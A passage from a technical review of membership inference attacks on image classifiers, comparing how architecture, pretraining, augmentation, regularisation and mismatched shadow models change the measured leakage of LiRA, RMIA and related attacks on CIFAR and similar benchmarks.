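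An attack classifier trained on a shadow model's outputs was also more accurate against Swin-T than against ResNet-50. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 93.4% against Swin-T and 87.4% against ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, it was 69.0% against Swin-T and 63.9% against ResNet-50, and the attack on Swin-T did better throughout training.

Zhang and colleagues partly blame attention, but their evidence comes from a different kind of attack, which reconstructs training images from the gradients a model computes during training. When they gave the attack gradients from only one part of a vision transformer, the attention layers produced better reconstructions than most other parts, and the first layers, which turn the image into patches, produced much better ones than the attention layers. Neither result is much evidence about an attacker who sees only the finished model's outputs.

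Their own membership test of ConvNeXt-T suggests that attention is not the main cause of the higher leakage. ConvNeXt is a CNN that uses many transformer design choices but has no attention. The attack classifier's accuracy was 63.9% on ResNet-50, 69.0% on Swin-T and 74.7% on ConvNeXt-T. If attention were the main cause, accuracy on ConvNeXt-T should have been close to that on ResNet-50, but it was higher than on Swin-T, the transformer.

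Zhang and colleagues also point to three smaller design choices that ConvNeXt shares with transformers: where the network applies its activation functions, how its first layers process the image, and its use of layer normalisation, which rescales values within each image instead of across a batch. These choices fit the ConvNeXt result better than attention, which ConvNeXt does not use. It is therefore safer to say that modern designs leak more than ResNets under this recipe than to say that transformers leak more than CNNs.

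Even that summary may partly reflect how closely the models fit their training data. Training loss can differ tenfold even when training accuracy is above 99%, as it does in Chen and colleagues' log. The training recipe may also have suited the ResNets badly. Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 87% on CIFAR-10 under a half split, while Jebreel and Sánchez's smaller ResNet-18 reached almost 94% with a conventional recipe.

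In Chen and colleagues' experiments, attacks reached a balanced accuracy of at most 67.9% on Swin-T and 82.3% on ResNet-50. This appears to contradict the results above, but only the Swin-T was pretrained. Zhang and colleagues almost certainly trained their Swin-T from random weights, since its test accuracy on CIFAR-100 was at most 60%, compared with 85% for Chen and colleagues' pretrained Swin-T.

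Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which lets us check whether pretraining explains the conflict. The attack figures below are balanced accuracies.

| | ResNet-50, from scratch | ResNet-50, pretrained | Swin-T, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 61.9% | 81.5% | 85.3% |
| Modified entropy | 82.3% | 58.2% | 67.9% |
| Quantile regression | 81.1% | 72.6% | 65.2% |
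| RMIA | 72.8% | 65.9% | 62.4% |
| LiRA (five shadow models) | 74.5% | 59.9% | 64.1% |

Pretraining made the ResNet-50 harder to attack with all four methods. The best attack result fell by almost ten points, so pretraining could explain most of the 14-point difference between the original ResNet-50 and Swin-T. When both networks are pretrained, which network is easier to attack depends on the method. Quantile regression and RMIA work better on ResNet-50, while modified entropy and LiRA work better on Swin-T.

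The 58.2% for modified entropy is probably lower than the attack could achieve here. The pretrained ResNet-50 had a generalisation gap of 18.5 points, which would give simple label checking 59.3%, and a well-chosen confidence threshold should do at least as well. Even without this result, there is no consistent winner.

Pretraining is therefore the most likely reason for the conflict, and Chen and colleagues' result isn't evidence that transformers are safer. A direct test would be to train Swin-T with and without pretraining under one recipe and run the same attacks on both versions. Until then, Zhang and colleagues' finding still applies to networks trained from scratch, with the reservations about fit and recipe.

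Pretrained transformers can also be vulnerable to membership inference. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* fine-tuned only the last layer of a pretrained ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, on the tissue images of PatchCamelyon. With eight training images per class, the median TPR at 0.1% FPR was 84% for LiRA and 92% for RMIA. With 16 per class, it was 54% for LiRA and 50% for RMIA. These training sets are far smaller than those of the usual CIFAR benchmarks.

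### Depth and searched architectures

Extra depth has no consistent effect once a network is deep enough to fit its training set. Chen and colleagues' best balanced accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by two points from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34, then fell by 1.6 points for ResNet-50. ResNet-101 has almost twice as many weights as ResNet-50, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests, LiRA's TPR against it was 0.2 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 points lower on CIFAR-100. From Swin-T to Swin-S, the TPR rose by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 points on CIFAR-100. Most of these changes are about as large as the spread between repeats.

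Width seems to matter more than depth, though the evidence isn't directly comparable. Carlini and colleagues' width experiment started with very small networks, which had more room to improve their fit, while the depth comparisons started with networks that already classified nearly every member correctly. If size matters because larger networks fit their training data more closely, adding layers to those networks would have had little effect.

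EfficientNet-V2's layout came partly from an automated search instead of human design. Jebreel and Sánchez compared pretrained EfficientNet-V2 and ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10. At 0.1% FPR, online LiRA found 0.52% of members on EfficientNet-V2 and 0.78% on ResNet-18. EfficientNet-V2 was also more accurate, at 97.0% against 95.1%.

This is a weak exception to the pattern that more accurate networks leak more. The standard deviations were 0.13 and 0.17 points, and ResNet-18 had ten epochs of fine-tuning while EfficientNet-V2 had five. Twice as many passes over the members could alone explain the difference. The comparison does show that this searched design didn't leak noticeably more than a hand-designed one, but it didn't test searched networks trained from scratch.

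### What to hold fixed in a fair comparison

A fair comparison of architectures requires networks with the same members, the same non-members and the same starting point, either random weights or pretraining on the same data. In Chen and colleagues' table, Swin-T has a different starting point from the other networks, and this difference alone is enough to reverse the apparent ranking of transformers and CNNs.

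*LeakBoost* (2026) follows these rules. It trains ResNet-18, DenseNet (a CNN in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier ones), the older and shallower AlexNet, and a small vision transformer from scratch on the same half of the CIFAR training images. All four models use the same optimiser, learning rate, weight decay and batch size. Each can train for up to 400 epochs but stops after 20 without an improvement in validation accuracy, so the length of training can still differ between them.

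A training recipe that suits one architecture may not suit another. For example, a learning rate that works well for a ResNet may leave a transformer undertrained. A tester who wants to isolate the effect of architecture should use the same recipe for every network and check that each one trains properly. A developer choosing a model to release should instead compare the networks with each trained under the recipe that suits it best, since that is the version people will attack.

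To compare architectures fairly, the attack has to be equally strong against every target model. Each architecture needs its own shadow models, because shadow models with a different architecture usually weaken the attack. The number of shadow models, the number of queries and the way LiRA estimates variance should also be the same for every architecture. Each architecture needs several target models to distinguish a real difference from ordinary variation, especially when the TPRs are only half a percentage point apart.

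How closely each network fits its training data is the hardest thing to control. At a minimum, the tester should report training and test accuracy and the mean loss on members and non-members. A better test also compares the networks at the same training loss. For the two baseline networks in Jebreel and Sánchez's study, this would mean shortening ResNet-18's training so that its mean loss on members ends at about 0.008, the figure for WRN-28-2. The tester should also shorten the learning-rate schedule so that it finishes rather than stopping midway, and must use the same schedule for the shadow models.

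With 64 shadow models, this would take at most about seven hours on the graphics card Jebreel and Sánchez used. If the TPR on ResNet-18 stayed near 9%, the architecture would matter beyond its effect on training loss. If it fell to about 6%, a closer fit to the training data would be enough to explain the difference.

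## How the training recipe changes the result

With a fixed architecture, the training recipe can change the measured leakage more than 25-fold. Jebreel and colleagues trained WRN-28-2 networks on CIFAR-10 under 22 recipes. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, LiRA identified between 0.3% and 8.5% of members, excluding one recipe under which the network learned almost nothing. Sixteen of the 22 recipes gave more than 91% test accuracy, so test accuracy is a poor indicator of how much a network leaks.

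### From the baseline to pretraining

The main experiment compares three recipes. The baseline copies the 2021 LiRA setup. The regularised recipe adds standard measures that a careful developer might use to keep a network from fitting its training images too closely. The pretrained recipe keeps those measures and starts from a network already trained to classify ImageNet photos.

| | Baseline | Regularised | Regularised and pretrained |
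|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | flips, crops, Cutout | flips, crops, rotation, colour changes, CutMix | same as regularised |
| Dropout | none | 10% | 25% |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum | SGD with momentum | AdamW |
| Epochs | up to 100 | up to 100 | 5 |

Dropout sets a random share of a layer's outputs to zero at each training step, so the network can't depend on any one combination of them. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the standard method for updating the network's weights one batch at a time, and AdamW is a variant that adapts the step size for each weight.

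The last three columns give the TPR at 0.1% FPR for LiRA with 256 shadow models.

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | Online | Online, shared variance | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, baseline | 99.9% | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, regularised | 98.8% | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 98.7% | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
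| CIFAR-100, baseline | 96.8% | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% | 11.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100, regularised | 79.8% | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 92.7% | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% | 2.2% | 0.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the standard online attack found about a quarter as many members after regularisation and a twentieth as many with pretraining, while test accuracy rose. These factors somewhat overstate the drop in leakage, because the shared-variance attack works better than the standard one on the less overfitted networks. The higher of the two attacks' TPRs falls from 10.3% to 3.5% and then 0.8%. A tester who ran only the standard offline attack on the pretrained networks would get 0.1%, the same as guessing, and might wrongly conclude that they leak nothing.

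Regularisation had a worse trade-off on CIFAR-100. The TPR fell by a factor of five, but test accuracy also fell by one percentage point, and the network misclassified a fifth of its training images. Pretraining then raised test accuracy by 15 percentage points but lowered the TPR only from 3.1% to 2.4%.

Regularisation works mainly by lowering the network's confidence on its members. On CIFAR-10, the mean training loss rose from 0.003 to 0.135, which means that the geometric mean confidence in the correct label fell from 99.7% to 87%. On test images, it fell only from 80% to 78%. CutMix probably explains much of this. If 30% of a cat picture comes from a picture of a ship, the training label becomes 70% cat and 30% ship, so being almost certain about any training image does less to reduce the loss.

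Some of the drop may come from the attack rather than the network. Jebreel and Sánchez queried every target with flipped and shifted copies, but the regularised networks also trained on rotated, recoloured and mixed images. Li and colleagues report that in a study by Yu and colleagues, an attacker who knew the exact augmented copies used in training did better against some models trained with augmentation than against models trained without it. An attack that used rotation and CutMix might therefore identify some of the members that Jebreel and Sánchez's attack missed.

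### What pretraining contributes

The pretrained recipe also uses a different architecture, EfficientNet-V2, but the change of architecture explains little of the drop. The pretrained ResNet-18 that Jebreel and Sánchez used as a control had a TPR of 0.8%, compared with 2.7% for the regularised ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

This control still doesn't isolate pretraining, because the fine-tuned ResNet-18 also had more dropout and a different optimiser, and it trained for ten epochs instead of up to 100. A network trained on each member only ten times has much less opportunity to memorise it. Without pretraining, ten epochs would probably give a much less accurate model, so pretraining may help mainly by making short training good enough.

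Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On CIFAR-100, their pretrained ResNet-50 ended with a mean training loss of 0.0006, lower than the 0.0029 of the same network trained from scratch. The best attack still reached a balanced accuracy of 72.6% on the pretrained network, compared with 82.3% on the one trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, pretraining lowered the best balanced accuracy only from 60.3% to 58.7%, and LiRA with five shadow models did slightly better on the pretrained network. Fine-tuning until the loss is nearly zero therefore removes much of the protection that pretraining gives. Small training sets also weaken it. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* reports that most attacks on its fine-tuned networks worked better with fewer images per class.

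### Augmentation

The 22-recipe experiment used WRN-28-2 and online LiRA with a shared variance, so its figures are best compared with the 9.1% for ResNet-18, not the headline 10.3%. These eight recipes differ only in augmentation, and all use a weight decay of 0.0005 and no dropout.

| Added to flips and crops | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0004 | 0.286 | 93.0% | 8.5% |
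| Rotation | 0.0010 | 0.239 | 93.4% | 8.0% |
| Cutout (the baseline) | 0.0079 | 0.206 | 93.8% | 5.9% |
| Rotation, Cutout | 0.024 | 0.221 | 93.1% | 4.2% |
| Rotation, Cutout, colour, mixup | 0.122 | 0.242 | 92.7% | 1.9% |
| Rotation, colour, CutMix | 0.180 | 0.286 | 93.7% | 1.9% |
| Rotation, Cutout, colour, mixup, CutMix | 0.170 | 0.270 | 92.1% | 1.2% |
| Rotation, Cutout, colour, CutMix | 0.238 | 0.323 | 91.3% | 0.8% |

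Combining rotation, colour changes and CutMix, without Cutout, gives the best trade-off between leakage and accuracy. It removes more than two-thirds of the baseline's leakage and lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Adding Cutout more than halves the remaining TPR but lowers accuracy by 2.4 points.

Jebreel and Sánchez prefer CutMix to mixup for privacy, citing TPRs of 1.87% for CutMix and 1.93% for mixup. That difference is too small to mean anything, and only the mixup recipe includes Cutout. When both recipes include Cutout, the TPR is 0.8% for CutMix and 1.9% for mixup, which supports their choice much better, but the CutMix network is 1.4 percentage points less accurate.

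Li and colleagues tested techniques one at a time on top of flips and crops, using ResNet-18 for the CIFAR datasets and their small CNN for SVHN. Each cell gives LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR, with test accuracy in brackets.

| Added to flips and crops | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% (92.8%) | 34.2% (70.3%) | 5.3% (92.6%) |
| Cutout | 7.7% (93.1%) | 34.7% (70.3%) | 4.4% (93.1%) |
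| Colour changes | 8.2% (92.7%) | 34.2% (70.3%) | 5.3% (92.6%) |
| Random pixel noise | 8.3% (92.6%) | 33.8% (69.7%) | 5.3% (92.6%) |
| Mixup | 5.2% (93.0%) | 32.7% (71.2%) | 3.4% (93.4%) |
| Label smoothing | 5.2% (92.9%) | 39.2% (72.2%) | 7.9% (93.7%) |
| DisturbLabel | 5.9% (92.7%) | 19.5% (69.9%) | 4.7% (93.2%) |
| Distillation | 7.0% (93.2%) | 28.7% (72.6%) | 3.1% (90.8%) |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 23.8% (82.2%) | 68.6% (51.3%) | 10.6% (86.2%) |

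Flips and crops themselves have a large effect. Without any augmentation, the TPR was 20.4% on CIFAR-10 and 54.3% on CIFAR-100, and test accuracy was 10 and 16 points lower, respectively. The attack used a single query per image against these models, because also querying flipped and cropped copies made it weaker.

Cutout, colour changes and noise had almost no further effect on the CIFAR datasets, and Li and colleagues conclude that augmentation is not necessarily an effective defence. This seems to contradict the 2026 results, where Cutout alone lowered the TPR by 30%. The techniques share names but differ in strength:

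- Li and colleagues' Cutout removes an 8×8 square, a sixteenth of the image. In the 2026 recipes the square is 16×16, a quarter of the image.
- Their colour settings are 0.05, barely visible, compared with 0.4 for brightness, contrast and saturation in 2026.
- Their mixup draws the blending ratio from a distribution that favours the extremes. In about 41% of blends, one image supplies more than 90% of the mixture, compared with 20% for the even distribution used in 2026.

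Li and colleagues chose these strengths for high test accuracy, as most developers would. A recipe tuned only for accuracy may therefore protect members much less than one tuned with privacy in mind, even if both use the same techniques.

The effect of a technique also depends on the rest of the recipe. Mixup slightly lowered the TPR on CIFAR-100 when combined with flips and crops. Used alone, it raised the TPR from 54.3% to 75.9% and lowered accuracy by almost five points.

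Later papers differ in how they describe Kaya and Dumitras's 2021 study of when augmentation helps against membership inference. According to Li and colleagues, Kaya and Dumitras tested seven techniques and found it difficult to weaken attacks substantially while also improving generalisation. Jebreel and Sánchez cite the study as evidence that measures against overfitting, especially in combination, can substantially reduce attack success. Both descriptions can be right if single techniques help little and combinations help more, which is also the pattern in the 2026 table. But Kaya and Dumitras relied on attacks that threshold the confidence or loss, so their results may not carry over to low FPRs.

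### Dropout and weight decay

The next recipes keep the baseline's flips, crops and Cutout but change either dropout or weight decay. The baseline, with no dropout and a weight decay of 0.0005, has 93.8% accuracy and a TPR of 5.9%.

| Change to the baseline | Loss ratio | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% dropout | 5.1 | 92.8% | 3.2% |
| 25% dropout | 3.1 | 92.2% | 2.2% |
| 35% dropout | 2.4 | 91.5% | 1.7% |
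| 50% dropout | 1.8 | 90.0% | 1.0% |
| Weight decay 0.00005 | 17.6 | 92.6% | 4.8% |
| Weight decay 0.005 | 2.1 | 92.2% | 1.4% |
| Weight decay 0.01 | 1.4 | 89.3% | 0.5% |
| Weight decay 0.05 | 1.0 | 18.9% | 0.1% |

Raising the dropout rate always reduced both leakage and accuracy. Jebreel and Sánchez see diminishing returns beyond 25% dropout, since going to 50% lowers the TPR by only 1.2 points. But that is more than half of the TPR that remained at 25%, so someone who needs strong protection might accept losing 2.2 points of accuracy.

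Lowering weight decay doesn't always increase leakage. Jebreel and Sánchez describe a weight decay of 0.00005 as too weak to regularise the network, but the network trained with it leaked less than the baseline, which used ten times as much. Its loss ratio was also lower, at 17.6 against 26.1. The difference in TPR is 1.2 points, and the standard deviation across their baseline ResNet-18 targets was only about 0.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A more likely one is that the network fitted its members less closely, since its training loss ended at 0.0146 instead of 0.0079. Training stopped after 20 epochs without improvement, and the weaker penalty may have led to an earlier checkpoint.

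They also call a weight decay of 0.001 nearly optimal, but tested it only with CutMix, rotation, colour changes and 10% dropout. With those settings, raising the weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.001 changed the TPR from 1.4% to 1.2% and accuracy from 93.0% to 93.2%. Both changes are small enough to be noise.

Comparing recipes at the same accuracy gives a better idea of what each measure costs. Four of them reached between 92.1% and 92.3%:

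| Recipe, with flips and crops | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Cutout, 25% dropout | 92.2% | 2.2% |
| CutMix, 25% dropout | 92.3% | 1.6% |
| Cutout, weight decay 0.005 | 92.2% | 1.4% |
| Rotation, Cutout, colour, mixup, CutMix | 92.1% | 1.2% |

Dropout looks like the least efficient choice here, but this result covers only one small architecture, and dropout might do better in a network with more spare weights.

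### Changing the labels

Label smoothing trains the network on labels that give the true class less than 100%. Li and colleagues used 70.3% for the true class on CIFAR-100 and divided the rest equally among the other 99. Smoothing did not consistently reduce leakage, even though it stops the network from learning to be almost certain about its members. The TPR fell from 8.2% to 5.2% on CIFAR-10 but rose on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. A simple attack based on the network's highest confidence improved on all three datasets, which agrees with earlier reports that smoothing increases leakage.

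A possible explanation is that smoothing gives members a recognisable pattern. A network that fits the smoothed labels well returns close to 70% confidence on every member, while its confidence on other images varies more. An attack can use that difference even though smoothing lowers the members' confidence. This doesn't explain why CIFAR-10 behaved differently, so a tester should measure the effect on each dataset.

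DisturbLabel gives a random share of the training images wrong labels. It reduced the CIFAR-100 TPR from 34.2% to 19.5% and cost only 0.4 points of accuracy, the best result for any single technique in that comparison. Chen and colleagues also used wrong labels, but their attacks became more successful as the share of wrong labels grew. The difference is that DisturbLabel keeps drawing new labels during training, so the network has no fixed mistake to memorise. Chen and colleagues assigned the wrong labels once and kept them. Their ResNet-18 then memorised nearly all of them:

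| Wrong training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Label-checking rule (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.98% | 62.3% | 68.8% |
| 1% | 99.98% | 61.9% | 69.1% |
| 5% | 99.98% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| 10% | 99.96% | 49.5% | 75.3% |
| 20% | 99.98% | 38.1% | 81.0% |
| 50% | 99.95% | 14.0% | 93.0% |

If half the labels were wrong, the label-checking rule would be right 93% of the time, but the classifier's test accuracy would be 14%, too low for release. A label error rate of 1% is more realistic and barely changes the rule's average accuracy. The few mislabelled images may still be at high risk because the network has to memorise them.

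In distillation, the target trains on the output probabilities of another network that has already trained on the same images. On CIFAR-100, distillation lowered the TPR to 28.7% and raised accuracy by 2.3 points. The SVHN figure in the table looks even better, but some of those networks probably failed to train properly. Their training accuracy averaged 95.1%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

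### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is meant to protect a classifier against tiny, deliberate changes to an image that make it predict the wrong class. At each step, the algorithm searches for a small change to each training image that raises the loss, then trains on the changed images. Li and colleagues tested four versions, and all leaked more information about membership than ordinary training on every dataset. The simplest, PGD, almost tripled the TPR on CIFAR-10 and doubled it on CIFAR-100. With their small CNN on CIFAR-10, it raised the TPR from 6.6% to 17.1%.

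They explain this through memorisation. An adversarially trained network has to fit a whole neighbourhood around each training image, which gives each image more influence on the result. Adversarial training makes little difference for images that an ordinary network already memorises, and most of the extra leakage comes from images that would otherwise have been fairly safe.

However, a more robust model can leak less. On CIFAR-10, AWP, a version of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights, classified 45.9% of adversarially changed images correctly, compared with 38.8% for PGD. Yet the attack's TPR was 10.6% on AWP and 23.8% on PGD. This may be partly because AWP fitted its training set less completely, with 93.2% training accuracy compared with 99.2% for PGD. AWP's results also varied a lot between targets, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

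### Epochs and optimisers

Attacks on Chen and colleagues' ResNet-18 became steadily more successful as it trained on CIFAR-100, but in their log the network's fit changed very unevenly. The loss ratios are calculated from their reported losses.

| Epoch | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training loss | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.6% | 37.6% | 2.13 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 67.8% | 48.1% | 1.08 | 2.0 |
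| 100 | 71.4% | 48.7% | 0.97 | 2.3 |
| 110 | 99.0% | 61.6% | 0.054 | 32 |
| 120 | 99.6% | 62.0% | 0.026 | 69 |
| 200 | 99.98% | 62.3% | 0.0054 | 312 |

Between epochs 100 and 110, the network went from misclassifying more than a quarter of its members to classifying almost all of them correctly. The sudden change suggests that the learning rate dropped then. Stopping before that point would lower test accuracy by about 13 points. Stopping at epoch 120 would lower it by less than half a point and leave the training loss almost five times as high as at epoch 200, which should reduce leakage. A paper that reports the number of epochs but not the learning-rate schedule omits important information, because the schedule determines when most of the fitting happens.

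Little evidence exists on how the choice of optimiser affects leakage. In the original LiRA experiments of 2021, switching a WRN-28-10 between plain SGD, SGD with momentum and Adam barely changed leakage. The 2026 comparison adds little because it uses AdamW only with pretraining.

Unlike the other recipe changes, DP-SGD is designed for privacy. It limits how much each image can change the weights in one step and adds random noise. When Chen and colleagues used it to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the best attack result fell from 82% to about 70% in balanced accuracy, and from 9.4% to 3.1% in TPR at 0.1% FPR. The model's test accuracy rose from 62.3% to 67.7%. Noise strong enough for a meaningful formal guarantee normally lowers test accuracy, so the noise here was probably weak, and the limit on each image's influence may have acted as ordinary regularisation.

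### Generalisation gap or loss ratio?

The generalisation gap, the traditional measure for estimating leakage without training shadow models, was unreliable in the 2021 experiments. Networks with identical gaps could differ a hundredfold in TPR, and more accurate networks tended to leak more.

Li and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the gap and LiRA's success on CIFAR-10. This is limited evidence against the gap as a predictor, because their augmented CIFAR-10 networks all had average gaps between 6.7 and 7.4 points, a range too narrow for almost any measure to predict much. The gap predicts LiRA's success better when their adversarially trained networks are included. PGD training and training with no augmentation both gave gaps of about 17 points and had similar TPRs, 23.8% and 20.4%.

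Jebreel and Sánchez propose the loss ratio instead. They report that it has a clear monotonic relationship with online LiRA's TPR across 41 configurations, and that leakage is much lower when the ratio is below 2. Across the 22 WRN-28-2 recipes, the rank correlation between loss ratio and TPR, calculated from their table, is 0.96 (1 means the same order). The difference between test and training loss correlates almost as strongly with TPR, at 0.93.

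Two of those recipes show what the gap misses. One used only flips and crops, and the other added rotation, colour changes and CutMix:

| | Flips and crops only | With rotation, colour, CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 93.0% | 93.7% |
| Mean test loss | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| Mean training loss | 0.0004 | 0.180 |
| Average confidence on members | 99.96% | 84% |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 8.5% | 1.9% |

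The two networks behave almost identically on new images, so the difference in leakage has to come from how they behave on their members. Once a network classifies every member correctly, its training accuracy can't rise, so the gap between training and test accuracy no longer reflects how confident the network becomes on members. The training loss can still fall a hundredfold, and LiRA detects the change.

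The more accurate networks of 2021 probably leaked more because they also had a lower training loss. CutMix and pretraining can keep accuracy high, or even raise it, while lowering the network's confidence on its members. High accuracy therefore goes with high leakage only when the network achieves it by fitting its members very closely.

The loss ratio has its own problems, mostly when the comparison covers more than one dataset or kind of label:

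- The baseline CIFAR-100 networks had a ratio of 10 and a TPR of 15.8%, while the baseline CIFAR-10 networks had a ratio of 71 and a TPR of 10.3%. On Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records, LiRA found 4.5% of members at a ratio of only 1.7.
- At high values, the ratio changes much more than the leakage. Without Cutout or rotation, the WRN-28-2 had a ratio of 714. Adding rotation lowered it to 239, but the TPR fell only from 8.5% to 8.0%.
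- At low values, the order becomes unreliable. Two of the augmentation recipes had the same ratio, 1.59, and TPRs of 1.9% and 1.2%.
- Label smoothing can hide leakage from it. A network that perfectly fits Li and colleagues' smoothed CIFAR-100 labels has a loss of 0.35 on every member, measured against the true labels. With a test loss of 1.2, as in the 2026 baseline, its ratio would be only about 3.4. Yet smoothing raised the TPR on that dataset.

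A ratio near 1 can also mean that the network has learned nothing, as happened with the highest weight decay. Jebreel and Sánchez therefore advise reading the ratio alongside accuracy and test loss. It is most useful for comparing recipes on one dataset and one architecture with ordinary labels. A tester can then train one network per recipe, discard the recipes with poor accuracy, and train shadow models only for the few that remain.

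## Shadow models that do not match the target

Developers who test their own model can train the shadow models using the target's code and the same kind of images. An outside attacker has to guess the target's architecture, optimiser, augmentation and training set size, and find similar data. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) therefore lists detailed knowledge of the target's training among the assumptions behind LiRA's effectiveness.

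### How a wrong guess changes the scores

If the target was trained differently from the shadow models, its confidences may be higher or lower than theirs for reasons unrelated to membership.

In the earlier LiRA example, the unusual image's transformed confidences follow N(5, 1) for IN models and N(2, 1.5²) for OUT models. If the image is a non-member, it typically scores 2, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.02, strong evidence of non-membership. If the target's architecture raises all its transformed confidences by two units, the same non-member scores 4 and the ratio rises to about 2, which is weak evidence of membership.

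Moving the threshold can't fully correct this, because the shift also changes the ranking of the images. In the offline attack, a shift of two units is 1.3 standard deviations for the unusual image in the same example but 2 for the ordinary one, so the ordinary image moves up the ranking.

A wrong guess about augmentation can make the attack less accurate still, because augmentation changes how closely the target fits its members. In Jebreel and Sánchez's CIFAR-10 tests, average confidence on members was 99.7% under the baseline recipe and 87% under the regularised one, or roughly 5.8 and 1.9 after the logit transform. Baseline models scored about 1.4 on images they had not trained on. If an attacker uses baseline shadow models against a regularised target, a typical member will look like a non-member, because its score of 1.9 is much closer to 1.4 than to 5.8.

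### Wrong architecture, optimiser or augmentation

Carlini and colleagues tested these guesses separately on CIFAR-10 in 2021. Each attack used online LiRA with 64 shadow models and a shared variance, and they measured its TPR at 0.1% FPR.

- **Architecture:** The choices were three small CNNs and three wide residual networks. The attack worked best with the target's own architecture, but a similar one, such as WRN-28-1 instead of WRN-28-2, cost very little.
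- **Optimiser:** With a WRN-28-10, it hardly mattered whether the attacker guessed plain SGD, SGD with momentum or Adam.
- **Augmentation:** The choices ranged from no augmentation to flips, shifts and Cutout. Guessing correctly mattered more here than for the other two. The attacker used the guess both to train the shadow models and to create the extra queries, so a wrong guess weakened both.

They found that the attack also tolerated a mismatched architecture when they used 256 shadow models against public CIFAR-10 models. When the target was a ResNet-34, switching the shadow models from ResNet-34s to ResNet-18s or ResNet-50s lowered the TPR from about 5% to 4%, so the attack found about a fifth fewer members.

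Less similar architectures can weaken an attack more. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) tests two newer attacks that build on shadow models. One trains shadow models in several rounds, using the images it has already classified confidently to guide the next round. The other estimates how IN models would behave from similar images in the attacker's own data. Replacing ResNet-50 shadow models with VGG-16 had little effect on either attack, but MobileNetV2 weakened both noticeably. The paper attributes this to MobileNetV2's unusual layers, which widen and then narrow again. MobileNetV2 is also much smaller, which could be the reason instead.

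Mismatched shadow models don't always lower the measured TPR. In *GLiRA*, Galichin, Pautov and colleagues (2024) attacked a ResNet-34 using offline LiRA with 128 shadow models. Switching the shadow models from ResNet-34 to VGG-16 lowered the TPR at 0.1% FPR from 9.1% to 6.6% on CIFAR-100 but raised it from 2.3% to 3.2% on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 non-members, a 0.1% FPR allows only ten false positives, so the rise may be chance.

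### Shadow data from another source

In the CINIC-10 experiment described earlier, LiRA performed no worse when the shadow models were trained on separate data from the same distribution. Carlini and colleagues also trained the target on CIFAR-10 and the shadow models on CINIC-10's ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. The TPR at low FPRs fell, but the AUC rose considerably, which they did not explain.

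One possible explanation is that the ImageNet-trained models provide little information about how hard an individual CIFAR image is. The score would then depend mostly on the target's own confidence, and the attack would behave more like a single loss threshold, which also has a fairly high AUC but almost no success at low FPRs.

Zarifzadeh and colleagues report exact figures for a similar shift, with targets trained on CIFAR-10 and shadow models trained on either CIFAR-10 or CINIC-10. The figures are for offline attacks with four shadow models, averaged over ten targets.

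| | AUC, CIFAR-10 shadow data | AUC, CINIC-10 shadow data | TPR at 0.01% FPR, CIFAR-10 shadow data | TPR at 0.01% FPR, CINIC-10 shadow data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMIA | 71.0% | 66.8% | 2.91% | 0.22% |
| LiRA | 54.6% | 55.2% | 0.97% | 0.03% |

When the source of the shadow data changed, RMIA's AUC fell by about four points, but the attack found one thirteenth as many members. LiRA's AUC hardly changed, while its TPR fell to about a thirtieth of its earlier value. A reader who saw only the AUC would conclude that the source of the shadow data barely matters.

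RMIA was still the better attack after the shift. It also stayed ahead when the shadow models had a different architecture from the WRN-28-2 target, and its AUC advantage grew by up to three points. These comparisons used very few shadow models, the setting that suits RMIA best.

The size of the shadow training sets matters too. Galichin and colleagues trained a target on 50,000 CINIC-10 images and varied the number used to train each shadow model. LiRA became notably weaker when they raised this number from 50,000 to 75,000. They suggest the shadow models then generalised better than the target and no longer behaved like it.

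#### When a whole class is missing

Sometimes the attacker has no images of the class being tested. For example, an auditor checking whether a model was trained on illegal images usually can't keep such images to train shadow models. Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes*, simulated this by removing one class at a time from the attacker's data and testing the attack only on images of that class.

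On CIFAR-100 with its 20 superclasses, offline LiRA with 16 shadow models had an average TPR of 1.4% at 1% FPR, where random guessing would get 1%. A shadow model that has never seen a class gives it almost no probability, so even ordinary confidence from the target looks like strong evidence of membership. This causes many false positives. RMIA often did even worse because it divides the target's confidence by the shadow models' confidence, which is tiny for such classes.

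Quantile regression, which learns its thresholds from the target's own outputs, reached 3.8%. It also did slightly better than LiRA on CINIC-10. With 1,000 non-members per class, the test was too small to give a meaningful TPR at 0.1% FPR.

### Are matching shadow models unnecessary?

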